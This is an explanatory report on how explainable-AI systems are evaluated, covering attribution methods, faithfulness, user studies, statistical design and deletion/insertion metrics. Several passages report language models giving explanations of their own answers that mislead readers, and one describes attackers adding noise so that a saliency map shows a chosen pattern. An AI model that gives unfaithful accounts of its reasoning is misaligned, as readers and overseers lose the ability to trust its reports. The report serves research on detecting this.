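# Evaluating explainable AI systems on both the quality of their explanations and their robustness

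## The basic ideas of explanation, usefulness and robustness

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to show people why a computer model produced a particular output. Most models now in use learn from data and store what they learn as thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. An explainable system therefore adds an explanation to its output, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of weights or a few sentences of text. People who evaluate these systems mainly want to know whether the explanation helps anyone and whether the system stays reliable when its inputs change slightly, as they do in real use.

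In some fields, the law requires explanations. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation". Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this duty survives, although the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored.

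### One refused loan, explained three ways

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, work through a refused application from German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications from the 1970s. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict which applicants were bad risks. One applicant wanted 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months. The model's estimate of the risk was 70%, and the researchers had set the threshold for refusal at 25% to have enough refusals to study.

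An *attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For this applicant, the length of the loan had the largest number and pushed towards refusal. The checking account, with a balance under 200 marks, came second and also pushed towards refusal. Credit history came third and pushed towards approval. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or regions, and software displays the numbers as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

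A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Here it might be "If you had asked for 24 months instead of 48, with everything else the same, you would have got the loan." The 24 is invented; to find the true figure, someone would have to run altered applications through the model until the risk fell below 25%. A counterfactual explanation that a lender offers as advice is called *recourse*. Applicants tend to infer more from this advice than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes the advice will still hold after she has followed it for two years, although she will then be two years older and the model may use her age.

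The third explanation is a text written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave it the attribution and the applicant's details, and it wrote that the repayment period was "dramatically longer than the average" of about 18 months among approved applicants. The text ended with advice to ask for something closer to 18 months. Nobody had tested whether the model would approve an 18-month loan, so the advice was only a plausible suggestion, even though it sounds like a counterfactual.

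### Where the numbers in an attribution come from

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the model's score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Suppose x₁ is the length of a loan in months, with a weight of 0.03, and x₂ is the account balance in hundreds of marks, with a weight of −0.05. Then, for every applicant, each extra month adds 0.03 to the risk score and each extra hundred marks subtracts 0.05.

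A neural network's score is nonlinear, so the gradient differs from one input to the next and can be misleading. For example, a 48-month loan may already be so long that adding another month doesn't change the score. The gradient for loan length is then close to zero, even though the loan's length caused the rejection. A random forest's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and is useless as an explanation.

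Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input b, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and multiplying by the distance travelled. For feature i of a model f, with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, the attribution is:

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-t)\,b + t\,x\big)\,dt$$

SHAP, the method behind the loan attribution above, averages a feature's contribution to the prediction over all possible combinations of the other features.

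Both methods require a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent, and different decisions give different attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution is free of such assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two evaluators who use different methods or assumptions can therefore disagree about the same model.

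### The model, the explanation and the person

An evaluator can judge robustness, stability and usefulness separately. In this report, a model is *robust* if its predictions stay correct when inputs are perturbed or shifted. An explanation is *stable* if it changes little when the input, the training run or the explanation method's settings change slightly. It is *useful* to the extent that it improves a person's performance at a task, such as predicting the model's output, catching its errors or making good decisions.

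Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity. They use "robustness" to describe explanations, while Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, use it for both explanations and classifications. To understand a claim that a system is "robust", a reader needs to know whether the researchers compared the predicted label or the heatmap before and after the change.

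The difference matters because either property can occur without the other. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited texts with typos, deletions, reorderings and paraphrases. They explained each classification by removing one word at a time to find the top word, the one whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. With BERT, an older language model that many firms still use for sorting text, the top word changed in 47% of the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. Much of this instability came from rough edits. For BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, the top word changed in 83% of all cases after word deletion, which can remove the top word itself, but in only about 3% after synonym replacement or back-translation. A deliberate attacker can change an explanation more with a smaller edit. Chen and colleagues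 show an image to which an attacker has added faint noise, leaving the label unchanged but giving the saliency map a pattern the attacker chose.

Conversely, a fragile model can have a perfectly stable explanation. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every feature shifts by 0.1 in the unfavourable direction. The score moves by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, which flips the decision for any input within 1 of the threshold. The gradient, which serves as the explanation here, does not change.

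Attacks often degrade both a model's accuracy and its explanations. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects phishing links. Its accuracy was 86% on clean inputs and averaged 61% over attacks of increasing strength. SHAP values drifted most for the features with the steepest gradients.

| | Stable explanation | Unstable explanation |
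|---|---|---|
| **Robust model** | A linear credit score, for an applicant far from the threshold: small changes alter neither the decision nor the gradient | BERT on texts where its label survived the edits: the top word still changed in 47% of cases (Zhang and colleagues) |
| **Fragile model** | A linear model with 1,000 features: small nudges flip the decision, and the gradient stays the same | A phishing detector under attack: accuracy falls and SHAP values drift (Rajhans and Khawarev) |

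How stable a model's explanations are can depend on the method used to produce them. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks for reading chest X-rays, all of them almost perfectly accurate. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with one heatmap method, LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the most stable with another, Grad-CAM++. A claim that a model has stable explanations is therefore incomplete unless it names the method.

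### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what actually drives the model's output, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits this distinction to the language researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who also held that faithfulness comes in degrees. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, an ideal heatmap marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

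The best-known example of a heatmap that is convincing but misleading about its model comes from Adebayo and colleagues. They took an image classifier and a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and made a heatmap with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Then they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. This destroyed everything the network had learned, but the heatmap did not change. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A person looking at such a map would conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape, even though a network that could recognise nothing would produce the same map.

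Plain gradients did change in that experiment, so the fault lies with particular methods, and it persists. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a recent method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a network were randomised. It also notes that other researchers have criticised this kind of test.

Text can fail in the same way and still read just as smoothly. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines an applicant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The paper's model gave a 94% chance of default. The language model that wrote the explanation listed age, income and the venture as reasons for the high risk, but according to the attributions, all three had lowered it. The text omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest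 factor.

This was a single case with a small language model, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's text about the German loan matched the attributions on every point that Van den Bulck and colleagues checked. But this kind of check only compares the text with the SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether those values describe the model well.

Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, though neither does so alone. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more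 than correcting either of the listed factors. The notice accurately reflects how the method divides up the score, but it is poor guidance on what to fix. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, for example, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Most later work on testing explanations starts from the three-level scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

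At the most demanding level of evaluation, real users do the real task with the system's help. For example, doctors diagnose patients or loan officers decide applications, and the researcher counts errors caught or decisions improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the system's explanations compared against a tough baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. Such studies take time and money, and experts are hard to recruit.

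The middle level uses lay people and simplified tasks. In *forward simulation*, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related test, the participant also sees the output and says what would change it. Researchers can also show participants two explanations and ask which is better, but this measures something closer to plausibility.

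The cheapest level involves no people. A researcher computes a proxy metric, a score that stands in for usefulness. For the German loan, this could be the number of features in the explanation, or the fall in predicted risk when typical values replace those of the top three features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that this kind of model or explanation works, but researchers can easily skip those experiments.

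Metrics that need no people are more than a rough substitute for studies with people. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of such metrics (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), calls studies with people the gold standard for whether explanations help, but adds that people are badly placed to judge faithfulness. If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a bird photograph, a viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on that part or the explanation method misidentified what the model relied on.

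### Does improving one measure cost the other?

A bad system can score well on any one of these measures. An explanation that is identical for every applicant is perfectly stable but tells them nothing. A heatmap method that ignores the model's weights will produce stable, attractive pictures. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found a subtler case in experiments with image classifiers, where one training method could make models less dependent on misleading shortcuts while lowering the measured fidelity of their explanations. The study treats fidelity as a separate measure because neither robustness nor plausibility predicted it.

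An evaluator has to measure several properties, and improving one may improve or worsen another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes both effects for adversarial training, which makes a model robust by training it on the worst small changes to its inputs. This often leads image models to learn features that people find easier to interpret, but with other kinds of data it can make explanations less faithful. An evaluator therefore needs to determine whether a more robust model, or a more stable explanation, leaves the person who relies on it better or worse informed.

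## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who uses it

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and reported that explanations made people feel they understood an AI system better, but had mixed effects when that understanding was tested. An evaluator therefore has to give people a task and compare how well they do it with and without the explanation. This requires choosing the users, task, outcome, control groups and sample size, and committing to an analysis before collecting the data.

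### The user and the task

A loan officer needs an explanation that helps them notice when the model has made a mistake, while a refused applicant needs one that helps them find out what to change. The same explanation can help only one of them, so a study should recruit the people the system is for, or say whom its participants represent.

The task must be hard enough that participants need the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of image classification in which people often succeeded despite badly placed heatmaps, probably because they recognised what was in the pictures. The study in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using fake hotel reviews. People tell these from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, while the two models in the study were right on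 88% and 90% of reviews, so participants had few useful hunches of their own. Results from such a task may not carry over to experts, whose knowledge could make up for a bad explanation or help them get more out of a good one.

### What to measure

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output. Each prediction is either right or wrong, and to score it the researcher needs to know only what the model did, which is easier to establish than the truth about the case. Baer and colleagues regard this test as a minimum requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

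The main technical problem is leakage, where an explanation reveals the model's prediction. If an explanation highlights the word "filthy" in a review, a participant who has learned nothing about the model can still guess that it classed the review as negative. Some researchers therefore show explanations only in a training phase and remove them for the test. This method relies on memory, and participants in a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal reported they struggled to retain what they had learned. Arora and colleagues reduced the memory problem by giving one test review after every two training reviews.

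They also added an editing task, because they thought it too hard to predict a model's verdict after seeing only a few examples. Each of their 173 participants first guessed whether the model had called a review genuine or fake, then had three minutes to rewrite the review so that the model became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. During training, the screen showed the model's confidence after every edit and highlighted the words that an attribution method rated important. The highlights disappeared in the test. The results below are for BERT, the stronger of the two models.

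| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews flipped | Average fall in confidence at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 12% | 9 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around one input | 56% | 8% | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57% | 14% | 10 |
| Word weights from a linear model that imitates BERT | 61% | 21% | 15 |
| The same weights, plus the 20 most telling words for each verdict | 56% | 32% | 24 |

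None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. In the editing task, the version with the lists of telling words clearly helped more than giving no explanation, while LIME and Integrated Gradients made no significant difference. An evaluator who used only forward simulation would have concluded that none of the explanations helped.

Editing also shows whether people pay attention to an explanation. The top fifth of highlighted words received between a third and a half of all edits. But editing measures a narrow skill, since a person may know which words push a model towards "genuine" without knowing when the model is wrong. It is also slow. Each participant in this study worked for about 90 minutes.

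Catching errors is closer to what a loan officer or a doctor needs. The researcher includes cases that the model gets wrong and counts how many the participants notice. To do this, the researcher needs to know the right answers and have enough wrong ones, which are rare when the model is accurate. The test may also show that people who can predict a model still can't correct it. Arora and colleagues cite a study of models that estimate house prices, in which participants could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and could not correct the mistakes of any model they saw.

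Decision accuracy measures how good people's final decisions are when they work with the system. It comes closest to what most systems are for, but it mixes the effects of the prediction, the explanation and the person's own skill. An early trial separated these with some care. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces, most of them after seeing a neural network's guess. Some groups also saw a saliency map:

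- One group saw maps made with Integrated Gradients from the network that had made the guess.
- Another saw maps from a network trained on doctored photographs, in which the brightness of the background gave away the age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- A third saw random maps, which highlighted blobs near the edge of the picture.

All three groups saw guesses from the same network, so any difference between them had to come from the maps. People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and people who saw the network's guess without a map were wrong by 8.4. The average error was 8.0 years with the real maps, 8.5 with the maps from the doctored network and 8.7 with the random ones, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The error also averaged 8.0 years in a group that saw no maps but had the network presented to them as a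 teammate called Pat.

The maps did not significantly change people's trust in the network either. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the network's. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and the real ones 5.37. Some noticed that the random maps highlighted the wrong places but accepted the network's guesses because they sounded right. The trial does not rule out moderate effects, because its confidence intervals included guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's with real maps and up to 1.48 years further away with random ones.

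### Relying on the model only when it is right

How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. A loan officer follows it on 72 of those 80 and overrules it on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong, so she makes 84 correct decisions and agrees with the model 80 times. If a persuasive explanation then leads her to accept every output, she agrees with the model all 100 times but makes only 80 correct decisions, and a study that measured trust as agreement would record an improvement.

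The remedy is to report separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Chu and colleagues split their data in a similar way, by whether the person and the network were each better or worse than average. Seeing the network's guess generally helped when the person was inaccurate, but could do harm when the person was accurate and the network was not. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust even when the network was far off, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

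Showing the network's uncertainty did somewhat better. One group saw the range of the network's three most likely ages, such as 27–29 or 27–35, and learned that a wide range meant uncertainty. When the person was inaccurate and the network accurate, this display cut the error by 4.55 years compared with people working alone. Of the three displays with the lowest overall error, it was the only one that did no significant harm when the person was accurate and the network inaccurate. The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the result supports testing uncertainty displays alongside explanations but does not prove that they work better.

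Later results on reliance also conflict. In the studies Baer and colleagues review, some explanations made people rely more on the AI whether or not it was correct, while others reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

### Controls, and why satisfaction misleads

Comparing people who see an explanation with a group that sees only the model's output shows what the explanation adds. It doesn't show whether the explanation's content matters, since people may respond to the mere presence of a heatmap or a helpful sentence. Testing that requires another group, whose explanation looks normal but carries no information. This can be a random map for images or an uninformative sentence for text. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*, a term from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people will accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

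In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used both controls in a study of a chess assistant. Participants practised on puzzles about forks and pins, two common tactics, and then solved test puzzles without help. When someone chose a wrong move in practice, the assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

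The test score rewarded few moves and little time. The group with useful explanations scored 0.129, significantly higher than the 0.102 of the group with empty ones. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from the score of the group with useful explanations. Part of the gap between the first two groups could therefore come from empty explanations doing harm, and comparing only those two would have made the evidence that useful explanations help look clearer than it was. The empty-explanation group had scored well during practice, but its average fell by 21% in the test.

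The survey would not have revealed any of this, because the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the assistant or their ratings of how much the explanations explained. People given empty explanations were no more satisfied than people given none, although the researchers had expected them to be. The researchers suspect this was partly because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which interrupted two groups but not the third. Apart from the explanation, the screen should be the same for every group.

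Finding no difference in satisfaction doesn't establish that satisfaction was equal, especially with only about 30 people per group. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, therefore tested for equivalence directly. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long life ahead should start later, because the monthly payments are then larger. An empty one restated that the recommended age would produce the most money.

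On the test, people who saw useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who saw empty explanations and 2.9 for those who saw none. They also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either control group. The results for the two control groups were equivalent to within half a year. But satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent for useful and empty explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although this result only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

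Satisfaction with the practice session did correlate with error, at −0.39. People who did well were more satisfied with the practice whichever explanations they had received, so even this rating reflects the person's success more than the explanation.

In both studies, researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and these taught people the task. The results therefore show that satisfaction can fail to reflect a real difference in quality, but not how useful an attribution method's output would be.

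### Planning a study: sample size and analysis

Baer and colleagues studied how faithful an explanation must be, which they call its "correctness", before it helps anyone. Their study is a good model for others because they state the reasons for its design. In most real systems nobody knows the true reasons for an output, so they built an artificial system. Each participant saw a wandering line on a chart, and a simulated AI put the line into Class A if it contained a particular peak and Class B if it contained a particular valley. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so nobody could find the relevant one by eye. A heatmap showed where to look, but participants still had to see whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley, so the explanation could stay on screen during the test without giving away the answer.

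The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to four groups. For one group, the highlighted region covered the whole relevant stretch. For the others, they shifted it sideways to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, without changing its general appearance. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

To choose the number of people, the researchers first needed an estimate of how much individuals would differ. They assumed that accuracy could fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.95. A uniform distribution over a range of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 0.60/√12 = 0.173. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two group averages is then:

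$$0.173 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} \approx 0.035$$

A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 2.5 standard errors, or 8.6 percentage points, which is a little under two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. Detecting a loss half as large with the same probability would require four times as many people.

The sample size calculation should count people, since repeated answers from one person resemble each other. Chu and colleagues counted guesses instead, calculating that they needed 546 per group to detect a one-year difference, and collected about 828 from some 83 people. Their later analysis allowed for differences between participants and between photographs, but ten guesses from one person still provide less information than one guess each from ten people.

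An ordinary significance test can show that a less faithful explanation does harm, but a non-significant result does not show that it is harmless. Baer and colleagues therefore added a *non-inferiority test*, which assumes a loss of at least 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20, unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Together, the two tests distinguish three situations that researchers often confuse: the data show a loss, they rule out a loss that matters, or they are too weak to do either. The 10-point margin is a judgement about how large a loss matters, and an evaluator of a medical system might choose a smaller one.

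Before collecting data, the researchers registered their hypotheses, sample size, analysis and rules for excluding participants. This prevents them from choosing, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most pleasing result. Exclusion rules can also affect the result. In the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues dropped 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took longer than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. They wanted to keep only genuine attempts, but a person may also fail to finish a puzzle because the explanation taught them nothing. An evaluator should settle such rules before seeing which group they favour.

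### What happened when the heatmaps were partly wrong

Accuracy fell as the heatmaps became less correct. About as many people could describe the simulated AI's rule afterwards when the heatmaps were 85% correct as when they were 100% correct, but hardly anyone could at 70% or 55%.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
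| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. It was also significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the non-inferiority test ruled out a loss of 10 points or more.

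In the step from 100% to 85%, the average fell by 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result neither establishes a loss nor rules out a serious one. The interval was wide because results varied more than planned. The standard deviation with fully correct heatmaps was .237, not the .173 in the plan. With that spread, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 points. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

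They interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping, but the averages fit a steady decline almost as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two steps down to 70%, and by then it was so close to chance that it had little room to fall further.

The averages also hide a split between people who learned the rule and people who did not. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned, rather than making everybody slightly less accurate. Reporting only the average of .690 would suggest that a typical user is right about 70% of the time, although few participants may have scored near that level. An evaluator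 should publish the whole distribution and find out what held back the people who did not learn. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the coloured regions when asked about the AI's rule and did not mention the line underneath, which suggests that some of them did not know how to read the display.

Some participants also predicted the AI well without naming the right rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the 11 who didn't name it may have known more than they could put into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule.

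When the heatmaps were fully correct, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy at .28 to .43. In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the link appeared mainly among people who predicted well, although that comparison rests on two small groups. At 70% correctness, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but the group's accuracy was .544. Ratings were therefore least informative for the people an evaluator most needs to find, those who had bad explanations or had failed to learn.

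The study has no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a heatmap that is 70% correct is worse than none. Such a heatmap might carry too little information or draw attention away from the right place. The simulated AI was also never wrong. A real model can rely on a misleading pattern, and a faithful explanation will then accurately show reasoning that is wrong for the task. Baer and colleagues propose that future work vary an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its correctness about the task, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation reveals it.

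### Explanations that language models write about themselves

One way to test a language model's explanation of its own answer is to ask whether a reader can infer from it how the model would answer a related question. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the same model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

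The reader must predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by Hase and Potts, uses another language model as the reader and warns it that predicting the correct answer will not work, because the model under study makes some mistakes.

Readers can often predict the second answer from the first answer alone, so a fair test measures what the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain in the reader's accuracy by the largest gain that was possible:

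$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If readers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the normalised gain is 8/30, or about 0.27. A value of 1 means that readers predict perfectly with the explanation, and a negative value means that it makes their predictions less accurate.

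The researchers tested 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from datasets about health, income and employment, and the cases in each of these pairs differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Explanations from all 18 models improved the readers' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. This gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

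Explanations led every reader to the wrong prediction in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Much of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, readers still got roughly nine tenths of the gain. The remaining difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, was consistent across model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. But an explanation may help mostly by giving sensible reasons why anyone would choose that answer.

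The method is harder to apply when the output is a whole text. Limpijankit and colleagues used software to split each explanation into points, then had people check how many appeared in the model's next output. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical figure is less reliable because the software split those explanations correctly only 57% of the time. There is no comparison without explanations for either figure, so they measure how closely the model's outputs matched its explanations, not how much people learned from them.

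More realistic behaviour is also harder to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They tested explanations by whether they helped a reader predict the effect of such an edit. An explanation's score can depend on who reads it. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

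Most of this work uses language models as the readers of explanations, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and language models the same kind of test, with yes-or-no questions and explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The 28 human participants predicted 63.4% of answers correctly with explanations and 61.4% without them, a difference of about 14 predictions in 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

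Hong and Roth used language models as readers. Averaged over a larger set of explanations, weak models gained about 31 points and strong ones 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Model readers can be used to test thousands of explanations cheaply, but on this evidence the results would greatly overstate how much those explanations help people.

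## Scoring explanations without people, and checking the scores against people

Baer and colleagues needed 200 people to compare four versions of one heatmap. A developer with a dozen explanation methods can't repeat that for each, so most developers rely on proxy metrics, which software computes without participants. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers sorted into 41 groups. About half of the groups draw on five papers or fewer, and few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. An evaluator therefore has to know what each metric measures and whether it predicts anything that matters to the people who will read the explanations.

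### Deletion and insertion

If an explanation ranks a feature first, removing that feature should change the output a lot. A deletion test checks this by replacing features with a baseline value in ranked order until all have been replaced, and recording the model's score after each replacement. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell sooner.

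For example, the model f = 3a + 2b + c has a score of 6 when all three features equal 1. If an explanation ranks the features a, b, c, replacing them in that order with a baseline of 0 gives the scores 6, 3, 1 and 0. The area under these scores is the sum of the averages of neighbouring scores, 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7. If the score had stayed at 6, the area would be 3 × 6 = 18, so the normalised area is 7/18, or 0.39. The reverse order gives the scores 6, 5, 3 and 0, and a normalised area of 11/18, or 0.61.

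Neither number means much by itself. On this model, no order can score better than 0.39 and a random order averages 0.50, so the useful range is narrow. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore advise comparing every score with that of a random or naive explanation.

An insertion test instead starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area is better. For the model above, the order a, b, c gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6, an area of 0.61. When a model simply adds up its features, as this one does, the deletion and insertion areas always sum to 1, so the two tests rank explanations the same way.

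Insertion and deletion scores can disagree when features duplicate each other. Suppose a model outputs 6 if either feature a or b is present, and feature c has no effect. One explanation ranks the features a, b, c, and another ranks them a, c, b, missing that b matters. On insertion, both score 0.83, since restoring a alone brings the output back to 6. On deletion, where lower is better, the correct ranking scores 0.50 and the faulty one 0.83, because the output stays at 6 until b is also removed, and the faulty ranking removes b last. An evaluator who used only insertion would not notice the mistake.

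### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models can't accept an input with a feature missing, so the evaluator has to replace it with something. The replacement often creates an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a loan of zero months or a photograph of a bird with a black square cut out of it. When the score drops after such a change, the evaluator can't tell whether the missing information or the unusual input caused the drop. Taking the replacement from another applicant avoids impossible values but can still create impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

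One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. But this produces a different model, which may rely on different features from the one being evaluated.

With ROAD ("Remove and Debias"), the evaluator keeps the original model and disguises the removal of pixels. Software fills in each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Many of those neighbours are missing too, so it solves for all of them at once. The evaluator then measures the classifier's accuracy as the share of removed pixels grows. If a heatmap highlighted a bird exactly and the evaluator instead blacked out that region, the network might recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, so it does not carry over to data such as a loan application, which has no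 such neighbours.

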